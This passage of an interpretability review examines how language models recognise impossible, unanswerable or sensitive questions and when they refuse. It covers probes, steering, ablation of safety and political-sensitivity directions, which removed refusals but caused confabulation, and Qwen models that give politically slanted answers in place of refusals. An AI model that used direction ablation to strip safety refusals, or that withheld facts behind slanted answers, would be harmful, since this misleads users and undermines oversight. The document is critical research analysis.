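The three explanations all concern a model that encodes an answer but declines to state it. Models also do the reverse, answering a question even when their hidden states indicate that it has no valid answer. Recognising a problem is therefore not enough to make a model decline. This is relevant to the first explanation, which holds that a model has to learn the link between recognition and response.

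### Impossible questions

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied questions that break a formal rule. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, for example, but models can reply that it is 0. The Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error because numbers have no such method, but models can reply "True".

Du and Hu built 800 pairs of questions about mathematics and 800 about Python. Both questions in a pair involve the same kind of operation, but only one has an answer. They tested 11 post-trained models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they found the 100 dimensions along which the hidden states of answerable questions varied most, and removed them from every hidden state. The impossibility direction is the average of what remains for impossible questions minus the average for answerable ones, and a new question's score is its cosine with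 that direction. On held-out questions, the average AUC was 0.939, and it ranged from 0.841 to 0.993 across models and subjects. Results for separate types of question, from a partly different set of eight models, are much less even:

| Type of question | Example | AUC, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 in the real numbers | 0.999–1.000 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970–1.000 |
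| Code that never finishes | list(count()) | 0.960–0.995 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.674–0.870 |
| Method that doesn't exist | (5).append(1) | 0.625–0.892 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552–0.958 |

The probe is almost perfect when a visible symbol, such as a minus sign under a square root, marks the question as impossible. It does much worse when the model has to calculate something first, as with the matrix. Du and Hu rule out length and difficulty as explanations, but those controls do not show how well a classifier could do from the symbols alone. The cotangent and "startswith" questions are both of types that the probe handles poorly, so its high average is poor evidence that a model recognised them as impossible.

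### From recognition to the reply

Du and Hu also steered four models along the impossibility direction as the models wrote their replies. They measured how often steering changed a model's behaviour and subtracted the rate for a random direction of the same size. Adding the direction made Mistral 7B treat valid questions as invalid more often than the random direction did, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code. Subtracting it made the model more likely to answer impossible questions that it had previously flagged, by 38 points in mathematics and 44 in code.

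These figures are for the most effective of four steering strengths, and the last one comes from only 27 questions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-14B responded about as strongly on code, but steering Qwen3-14B failed on mathematics in both directions. Still, the direction clearly influences some replies.

Steering almost never produced a refusal. When models notice an impossible question, they typically call it undefined or point out the error, and Du and Hu found no outright refusals among the 50 impossible questions in each of their tests. Their main conclusion is that the models recognise impossibility but fail to connect this recognition to a response. They argue this because the impossibility direction is nearly at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087. But a model doesn't need a refusal mechanism to say that 84 ÷ 0 is undefined, which is the correct answer.

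A more relevant comparison uses a direction that separates the impossible questions a model flagged from those it answered anyway. That direction's cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.40 in the six main tests. A positive cosine means that flagged questions lay further along the impossibility direction, on average, than answered ones, so weak recognition may explain some of the failures.

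Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, propose that the link to the reply exists but often loses to a stronger push towards answering. They gave ten models questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary supporting text. Before a model wrote anything, they computed

Δ = highest score of any token that starts an answer − highest score of any token that starts an admission of ignorance

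The model tends to answer when Δ is positive, and the sign of Δ matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Δ was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the attention heads and small networks that raise or lower Δ. Components that favour answering were generally concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Strengthening the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. The change mostly made the models more cautious rather than better at telling the two kinds of question apart. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately told them apart better than Δ did, with an AUC 0.082 higher. The models evidently lost some of the information in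 the components when they added up the contributions.

Du and Hu's results for base models bear on the first and third explanations. On mathematics, the impossibility probe had an average AUC of about 0.98 across six base models, so the signal existed before post-training. The cosine between the probe's direction and the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was also already low, and it differed by only −0.008 to +0.110 between the base and post-trained models. This fits the view that models learn to recognise many things during pretraining, and that post-training connects only some of them to a response. The low cosine adds little support for this view, because dividing by zero and asking for help with a crime have so little in common that there was little reason to expect one direction for both.

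### Unanswerable questions in ordinary language

A small exploratory experiment on Llama 3.1 8B found a wide apparent gap between recognising unanswerable questions and declining them. It used SelfAware, which mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, such as subjective questions and requests to predict the future. A probe separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. It also declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. The unanswerable questions it answered even lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the probe's scale than those it declined.

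Another language model classified the replies, and only 15 were checked by hand. Some of the apparent failures may also be reasonable replies, since a model can discuss a subjective question without making a mistake. The probe's task was also easy, because philosophical questions are worded differently from trivia. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that a classifier given only the words of a SelfAware question has an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for probes on five models' hidden states.

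Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on these, while the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73. Classifiers trained on the models' confidence in their answers scored 0.50 to 0.58, and asking the models directly whether a question's assumptions were sound gave 0.43 to 0.67. The probes still detected a modest internal signal on this much fairer test, and none of the output measures matched them.

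Wagner also tried to get Llama 3.1 8B to act on the signal, using 120 questions with false assumptions and 120 without.

| Instruction to point out false assumptions | False assumptions contested | Sound questions wrongly contested |
|---|---|---|
| Never given | 0% | 0% |
| Always given | 74% | 57% |
| Given for a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| Given for the 35% that the probe rated most suspect | 42% | 14% |

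The instruction made the model object much more often but barely more selectively. The selectivity came from the probe, which used information from the model's own hidden states. This result partly fits the second explanation, since it shows that wording can change how readily a model objects without tying its objections more closely to what it encodes.

These questions may not all be of one kind. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that probes transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. It remains unresolved whether models represent different reasons separately, because the apparent separation weakened when the researchers controlled for vocabulary.

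### Why a small cosine proves little

Du and Hu's cosine of 0.087 sounds like strong evidence that two mechanisms are separate, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Take two random directions u and v of length one in d dimensions, and rotate the axes so that u lies along the first. Their cosine is then just v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squares of all d coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so

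average of v₁² = 1 ÷ d

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a size of 1 ÷ √d, or about 0.016 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Du and Hu's cosines were 2 to 13 times that level, so the two directions they compared are slightly more aligned than chance would predict. The result rules out a single direction for both recognising impossibility and refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't show that the two processes are independent.

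The figure also depends on what the researchers first remove from the hidden states. With nothing removed, the average cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for Gemma 3 4B on code. Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to topic, format and other features that answerable prompts share. That is plausible, but the model's later layers receive the complete hidden state.

Directions can also interfere with each other when the cosine between them is small, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed for refusal. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. At the most effective layers, the cosines between them were only 0.09 to 0.19. Yet after the harm direction was subtracted, the model named an actress for a nonexistent film character, a question on which it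 had previously expressed uncertainty. Steering along the harm direction also changed how the model handled ambiguous questions, but steering along the ambiguity direction did not affect its refusals of harmful requests. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture this one-way influence.

Researchers can answer the objection by removing each direction in turn and measuring both behaviours each time, with random directions as a control.

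### What a double dissociation would show

Neuropsychologists apply the same logic to patients with brain damage. Suppose a patient can repeat a telephone number but cannot form lasting memories. The two abilities may depend on different processes, or forming lasting memories may just be harder and so suffer first from any damage. A second patient who forms lasting memories but can hold only a couple of digits in mind shows that difficulty alone can't explain both cases. Such a pair of cases is called a double dissociation.

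A double dissociation is evidence that two processes can be separated, since some damage affects the first more than the second and other damage affects the second more than the first. It does not show that the brain has a module for each, because the processes may share most of their mechanisms, and damage to different parts of one interconnected network can produce the same pattern.

Withheld answers and answered impossible questions do not form a double dissociation between what a model encodes and what it does, because the model encodes an answer in the first case and a flaw in the question in the second. The accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones that Zhao and colleagues studied are a closer match, because both kinds of mistake involve the same encoded property. Even these mistakes come from giving an intact model different requests, whereas a double dissociation compares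 different kinds of damage.

For safety refusal and declining through ignorance, a double dissociation has two requirements:

- Removing the safety direction greatly reduces safety refusals and leaves admissions of ignorance alone.
- Removing the ignorance direction greatly reduces admissions of ignorance and leaves safety refusals alone.

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, ICML 2026 workshop) compares the directions for safety refusals and admissions of ignorance in Llama 3.1 8B. Their average cosine similarity across layers was 0.049. In the most effective setting, removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while admissions of ignorance went from 82% to 88%, a change within the noise.

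The other half of the double dissociation is missing, because removing the ignorance direction had only a weak effect. If an intervention barely affects admissions of ignorance, we can't infer anything from the survival of safety refusals. This leaves a single dissociation, which is open to the same objection as the first patient, because admissions of ignorance may just be harder to disrupt. Training provides only indirect evidence. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B refused 93.8% of harmful requests before training that changed when it abstains and 98.4% after, but there was little reason to expect such training to stop it refusing.

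### Evidence that the two kinds of declining interact

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found an ignorance direction with a much stronger effect. They derived it from harmless questions with missing evidence, no solution or a false premise, and tested it on three models. When they added it to answerable questions, the models cited missing information or a mistaken premise as the reason for declining in 87 to 96% of valid replies. When they added the safety direction instead, the models almost always cited safety.

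But pushing the hidden states away from the ignorance direction also weakened safety refusals in all three models, while using a random direction had little effect. Removing the overlap with the safety direction reduced this side effect in two models but didn't eliminate it in any. The results therefore don't meet the second requirement for a double dissociation.

This does not contradict Aaliyan's result, which concerns how the safety direction affects admissions of ignorance, not the reverse. Subtracting a large multiple of a direction is also a stronger intervention than removing it, and may push a model towards answering anything. Lim and colleagues leave open whether their direction is specific to ignorance or reflects a general tendency to withhold answers, since adding it also made models withhold replies in open-ended conversation.

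In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the two kinds of refusal share a large component. They built 213 sets of four prompts, each set with the same topic and form. One prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, another asks for something sensitive, and each has a matched version that the models answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

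This is far above Aaliyan's 0.049, probably in large part because of the choice of prompts. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which every model declined both problem prompts and answered both controls, so each direction also captures whatever generally accompanies declining. Their topics include access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so a request for a nonexistent person's telephone number could also trigger a safety refusal. That would make the two kinds of declining look more alike than they are.

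The overlap is also asymmetric. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86% of the ignorance prompts and their controls correctly, but a probe trained on the ignorance prompts was correct on only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason in its last layers. If they are right, the shared component can show that a model is about to decline, but not whether it has an answer to withhold.

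## Where the explanations disagree and what tests show

Researchers can test the three explanations on four questions. In the table, "learned mechanism" means the model has learned to turn recognised harm or sensitivity into a response, and "wording and framing" means cues such as tone or sentence form trigger refusal. "Thin layer" means post-training mainly changed the first few words of a reply.

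| Question | Learned mechanism | Wording and framing | Thin layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the model settle on refusing? | While it reads the prompt, after recognising the content | While it reads the prompt, when it meets the cue | By the first few words of the reply |
| Does removing the sensitivity signal bring out the facts? | Yes, if the model encodes the facts separately from the signal | Only if the signal also carries the cue | Yes, if the removal changes the opening |
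| Do requests with the same meaning get the same response? | Yes, if the model recognises them equally well | No | No prediction |
| Do refusals account for most withheld answers? | Not necessarily, because the same recognition can lead to a slanted answer | No prediction | Mostly, because a slanted answer has to stay slanted throughout |

Several of these predictions are conditional, which makes them hard to refute. When an ablation fails to make the model state the facts, for example, a defender of the learned mechanism can always reply that the facts and the signal overlapped.

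### When does the model settle on refusing?

One natural picture is generation-time gating, in which the model has an answer ready and blocks it as it starts to write. Frank's measurements on Qwen3-8B show that this picture has to include the reading of the prompt. For each layer, Frank took the contribution x that the layer adds to the hidden state and computed how far it favours refusal words over the first word of an ordinary answer:

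push = x · (average of u over refusal words − u for the answer word)

Here u is a token's column in the matrix U, which converts hidden states into scores, and x is the contribution after the model's final rescaling. Subtracting the push on a matched control prompt from the push on the sensitive prompt at each layer gives a profile across the layers. Over 24 pairs of prompts, the profile at the last token of the prompt closely matched the profile at the first token of the reply, so the push towards refusal was present before the model had written anything.

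This is partly a matter of design, because a model chooses the first word of its reply using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so anything that favours a refusal has to show up there by the final layer. The profile also doesn't measure refusal itself, since Qwen3-8B answered most of Frank's political questions. Frank warns that the match does not identify which component is in control.

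A related measure in Phi-4-mini predicted refusal poorly in individual replies. Its correlation with refusal was 0.43 across several interventions, but −0.09 after Frank removed the average differences between interventions. The second figure is imprecise because most interventions produced nearly all refusals or nearly none.

Xu and colleagues found seven statements that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused, although it answered the same claims phrased as questions. As the model read each statement, they replaced its hidden states from the closing punctuation onwards with those from the question. All seven refusals disappeared, as did all seven in a separate set of cases. Replacing the hidden states at the punctuation mark alone changed nothing. This is causal evidence that the model depends on information in the hidden states of the later prompt tokens.

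Recognising harm and deciding to refuse may still happen at different times. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What the model knows but does not say*, using a model that translates hidden states into plain language. In training, this model is rewarded for descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the hidden states. A third model, which never saw the request, then classified each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

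Gemma 3 27B refused 14 unsafe medical requests in this experiment. A safety concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of them, but an explicit refusal appeared at that stage for only five. By the time the model answered, an explicit refusal had appeared for all 14. The learned mechanism predicts this order, though the sample is small. The translating model may also add content that is not in the hidden state, a risk that Hauke and colleagues acknowledge. A fluent description of a hidden state about a lethal dose will probably mention danger whether or not the state encodes it.

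The timing also depends on the question's format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by converting the hidden states at each layer into predictions of the next word. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the prediction for multiple-choice questions jumped to the correct letter in the middle layers, while for open-ended questions the first word of a refusal gained probability gradually.

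The jump to the correct letter occurred whether or not the models tended to refuse the open-ended version. This is good evidence that they can recognise the answer to a question they refuse, at least when it is among the options. It doesn't show that they retrieve the answer while refusing.

### When the model reasons first

In models that write out their reasoning, the choice between refusing and complying can come later, during that reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determines whether the model complies. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored compliance from 0 to 1 and found that the scores of replies to the same prompt after the same reasoning had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. The model's high refusal rate accounts for some of that consistency.

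They also took opening sentences that had determined the outcome in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and gave them to a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, with broadly similar effects. Both models probably learned the link between certain phrases and refusal from the teacher's text. This seems to fit the wording explanation, except that the cue is in the model's own writing rather than the user's prompt.

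Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, builds up as the model writes. When they added a harmfulness direction to the hidden states for a single step, refusal words became more likely in the next few layers, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it at every token the model wrote made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had answered before. A random direction made it refuse about 13% of them, and the harmfulness direction made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

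Repeating an intervention at every token also makes the total intervention much larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of size. Kompella and Mahajan don't extend the claim about timing to the second model they examined, which doesn't write out reasoning.

The most detailed account of how reasoning and refusal interact comes from OpenAI's larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* describes three separable directions in its hidden states:

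- The harmfulness direction captures how harmful a request appears before the model has reasoned about it.
- The mismatch direction captures whether the reasoning text fits the prompt.
- The refusal direction is the standard one from earlier work.

The researchers steered the model along each direction and also replaced parts of its reasoning text. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering damaged the model's abilities. The refusal direction gave the best linear separation of the three, yet steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. So high separability was a poor guide to causal influence, as with many of the probes discussed earlier.

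The mismatch direction affected how much the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering one way along it made the model comply immediately, while steering the other way led to self-doubt and repetitive loops. Combining this steering with changes to the reasoning text altered responses that neither intervention altered alone. In the study's interpretation, refusal depends jointly on an early impression of harm, the written reasoning, and a link that determines which of the two prevails.

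If that is right, there may be no single moment at which such a model decides to refuse. But the names of the directions are interpretations. When steering makes a model keep questioning its own reasoning, it may have induced doubt or just broken the model.

*Beyond a Single Direction* supports the claim that written reasoning helps sustain a refusal. In the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was kept and 70% when the researchers removed it.

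Timing does little to separate the explanations, because a learned mechanism and a reaction to wording would both begin while the model reads the prompt. The token-by-token comparisons behind the thin-layer explanation show where a model's written text changes, but a change in the first word of a reply can result from computation at any earlier token.

### Does removing the sensitivity signal release the truth?

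Frank concludes that ablating the political-sensitivity direction restores accurate answers in three of four models. None of the replies from this three-model panel described the wrong event after the ablation, but none had done so before it either. Human coders sorted the replies as follows:

| Direction removed | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Made up | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
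| None | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 32 |
| Political sensitivity | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Safety | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 32 |

Accurate replies rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two replies. The total including partly factual replies rose from 20 to 24. Removing the safety direction raised that total to 25, so the small gain is not specific to political sensitivity.

The four categories cover 31 of the 32 replies in the first row, so at most one was a refusal. The panel therefore provides almost no evidence about whether ablation makes a model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give. It mainly shows that ablation did not stop these models from stating facts they already stated.

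Frank counted refusals in a separate test and reports that ablating the political direction eliminated them in every model. Some models rarely refused even before the ablation. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused two of 48 prompts, and ablating one of the unrelated control directions changed its refusal rate by just as much.

Qwen3-8B refused more often, in 17 of 72 cases, which makes it the better test. Here the ablation removed the refusals but did not produce the facts:

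| Reply from Qwen3-8B | Political direction removed (96 replies) | Safety direction removed (48 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank describes 72% of the replies in the middle column as confabulation, or confident invention. Wrong events and wrong dates add up to only 59%, so the 72% must also include the generic filler. The replies come from interventions of several strengths, and the strongest may have damaged the model more generally.

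Removing the safety direction is no better at recovering the facts. Frank writes that the removal lifts political censorship in Qwen3-8B, but over half of the coded replies were still refusals or evasions, and none was accurate.

The overlap that Frank proposes between political sensitivity and historical facts could explain the confabulation, but so could the way Frank computed the direction. A difference between averages captures everything that distinguishes political prompts from control prompts, including their subject. Kazei found this problem in Qwen3-1.7B, where the difference between averages picked up topics and dates that a trained refusal probe largely ignored. Removing such a direction could make a model lose information about the question's subject, which would fit the replies about Pearl Harbor.

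Frank did clean the direction, but only of components associated with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. Historical subjects were not on that list.

The effect also depends on which prompts are used to compute the direction. A direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. A broader direction, computed from eight sensitive subjects, lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a difference of roughly four prompts out of 72. If the model had one general signal for political sensitivity that triggered refusal, the broader direction should have captured it better. The weak effect suggests that refusal depends largely on the individual subject.

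Frank's later study seems to contradict the confabulation result. Subtracting increasing amounts of a political direction reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals of Tiananmen prompts from 100% to zero, and AI judges labelled the replies under strong subtraction as direct factual answers. The study's human reviewers checked only whether replies were refusals, not whether they were factual, so the AI judges might well have given that label to a fluent account of the wrong massacre.

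A stronger test would be to measure the overlap before the ablation instead of citing it afterward, because the results could then contradict Frank's explanation. Dingeto's method yields a direction for correct answers, which researchers could compare with the political direction in many models. If Frank is right, ablation should produce more false answers in models where the two directions overlap more.

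### What the October revision changed

Frank posted the ablation study in March 2026 and, in an October revision, disclosed several problems with earlier analyses. These problems affect how far the results can be trusted.

The original Qwen3-8B experiment used four of its eight Tiananmen prompts both to choose the ablation strength and to evaluate the ablation. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts and reports that ablation still eliminates refusal. But without ablation, Qwen3-8B refused neither of the two new Tiananmen prompts and none of the eight other prompts, so the repeated test could not show that ablation removes refusals. Under two of the six settings, the model refused one of the eight other prompts after ablation.

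Estimates of how the political-sensitivity direction relates to the safety direction changed much more. Using eight pairs of safety prompts, Frank had found that the two directions partly converged. With 120 pairs, they were nearly at right angles in four of five models. The cosine for Yi-1.5-9B dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. In GLM-4, the cosine was as high as 0.93 with one set of political prompts but 0.16 at the same depth with a broader set.

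Small samples can be misleading. In a survey of 46 models, Frank compared how the models treated questions that are sensitive in China with how they treated parallel questions about other countries. When the number of questions of each kind rose from eight to 32, the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points to nine, and the gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74.

### Does the same meaning bring the same response?

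Existing paraphrase tests rule out a simple version of the learned mechanism, in which refusal depends only on the meaning of the completed message. For example, Xu and colleagues' reaffirmed questions drew fewer refusals than the matching direct statements. But a learned mechanism could still produce this result if rewording weakens the model's recognition of harm. A drop in refusals alone therefore doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm less well or responded to the wording itself.

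In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, Frank found that the same keyword produced different political-sensitivity scores in Qwen3-8B depending on the sentence around it. The score alone did not determine the response. Framing therefore seems to affect both what the model recognises and how it then responds, though the set is too small to show how much each effect contributes.

Translation is a cleaner comparison than most paraphrases because it can keep the content the same while changing almost every token. Kompella and Mahajan translated 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from English into five Indian languages. Midway through Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. These values are very high for directions computed from different scripts, which suggests that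 the model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model's uneven refusals across languages do not come from a failure to detect harm, but their measurements leave some doubt. Although harmful and harmless prompts differ along the same direction in English and the Indian languages, the difference was only about 60 to 67% as large in the Indian languages, and probes were about seven percentage points less accurate.

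Later stages of the computation differ more clearly by language. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 small networks called experts. Midway through the model, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two overlapped. This is consistent with a learned mechanism that has to connect a shared recognition of harm to a separate way of refusing in each language.

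The cause of the gap in refusals is less clear. Weakening an attention component that pushed against refusal made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered, with little loss of fluency, so recognition of harm can be present but outweighed. Adding the harmfulness direction also restored refusals, but this result is equally consistent with the recognition signal being too weak.

A more decisive experiment would strengthen the signal in each Indian language just enough to match English. If refusal rates then matched too, weak recognition would explain the gap; if not, the cause would have to be in the later steps.

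### Is refusal the right thing to count?

A model can withhold the facts without refusing, and the Qwen family seems to have moved in that direction. Frank put 16 politically sensitive questions to four Qwen models in Chinese. An AI judge, Google's Gemini, rated the slant of every answer that was not a refusal, from 1 for neutral to 5 for the Chinese Communist Party's account:

| Model | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
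|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, refusals fell from 25% to zero while slant reached the top of the scale. An audit that counted only refusals would rate the newest models as the most open of the four. Refusals had risen in the previous generation, so the decline was not steady.

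A second set of 24 prompts showed the same pattern. Refusals rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to zero in both Qwen3.5 models, while the slant score rose from 2.62 to 5.0. A fall from eight refusals to none in 24 prompts is unlikely to be chance. Still, four models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and Frank calls the pattern only suggestive.

The slant scores need more caution than the refusal counts, because the judge tends to score answers as politically slanted when a human reviewer does not. Frank advises treating the scores as rankings, and no human has checked the perfect scores for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's count of zero refusals depends partly on how one defines a refusal, since two of its answers were short official scripts that the judge rated as close to refusals.

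Two results suggest that the judge's scores reflect real slant. The judge gave every model about 1.0 on parallel questions about Western events, so it was not rating every answer as slanted. People also classified the Chinese answers of four models, and their ranking matched the judge's exactly. Among these four, the judge's average score was highest for Qwen2.5-7B (4.33), whose replies contained the most propaganda according to the human reviewers, and lowest for GLM-4 (1.08), whose replies contained none.

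A model that refuses some questions can still give more slanted answers than refusals. When Frank asked Qwen3-8B 120 political questions in English, AI judges labelled 9 replies as refusals, 17 as slanted and 84 as factual. When asked about Tibet, the model gave four slanted answers and four factual ones, and never refused.

Frank also added the political direction to the matched control questions, which have nothing to do with China. When added strongly enough, it made Qwen3-8B refuse up to 75% of the controls for Xinjiang. The model never refused the controls for Hong Kong or Falun Gong, but gave slanted answers instead. Each subject had only eight questions, and AI judges labeled the responses. If the result holds up, adding the same direction can lead to different responses depending on the subject.

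Models from different families also respond differently to similar steering. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) distinguishes a direction for recognising harm from one for carrying out a refusal. Steering along the recognition direction led Qwen and Mistral models to refuse, while a Llama model produced harmful content with warnings.

These results favour a learned mechanism with several possible outputs over one that can only refuse. They are harder to explain by a change in the first few words. The token-by-token comparison could settle this by checking Qwen3.5's predictions against its base model's at each position in Qwen3.5's slanted answers. A difference that persists deep into the answer would mean post-training taught the slant itself.

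### Rivals and levels

Missing knowledge is an alternative to all three explanations, because a model can't withhold a fact it never learned. The learned-mechanism and thin-layer explanations are mostly compatible. The first describes how a model gets from recognising a request to producing a response, and the second describes how little of the reply post-training had to change. Both can be true because a process that runs through many network layers can produce a change as small as a different first word.

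The explanations conflict only in their stronger forms. If post-training changed only the probabilities of a few opening words, it cannot also have reorganised how the model handles harm internally. The pruning experiments and the shifts in OLMo's harmfulness directions are evidence against this strong version of the thin-layer explanation.

Recognition and wording are rivals over what triggers a refusal, but both can contribute in the same model. Suppose researchers measure how strongly the hidden states encode harm or sensitivity (r) and record whether a cue is present in the wording (c, equal to 1 or 0). They could then fit

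log-odds of refusal = a + b₁r + b₂c

to many requests in which harm and wording vary independently. If recognition alone triggers refusal, b₂ should be close to zero. If wording alone does, b₁ should be close to zero once the cue is in the equation. Klerings and colleagues' work on Gemma 2 2B suggests that neither would be, since refusal there depended on both apparent harm and the form of a command.
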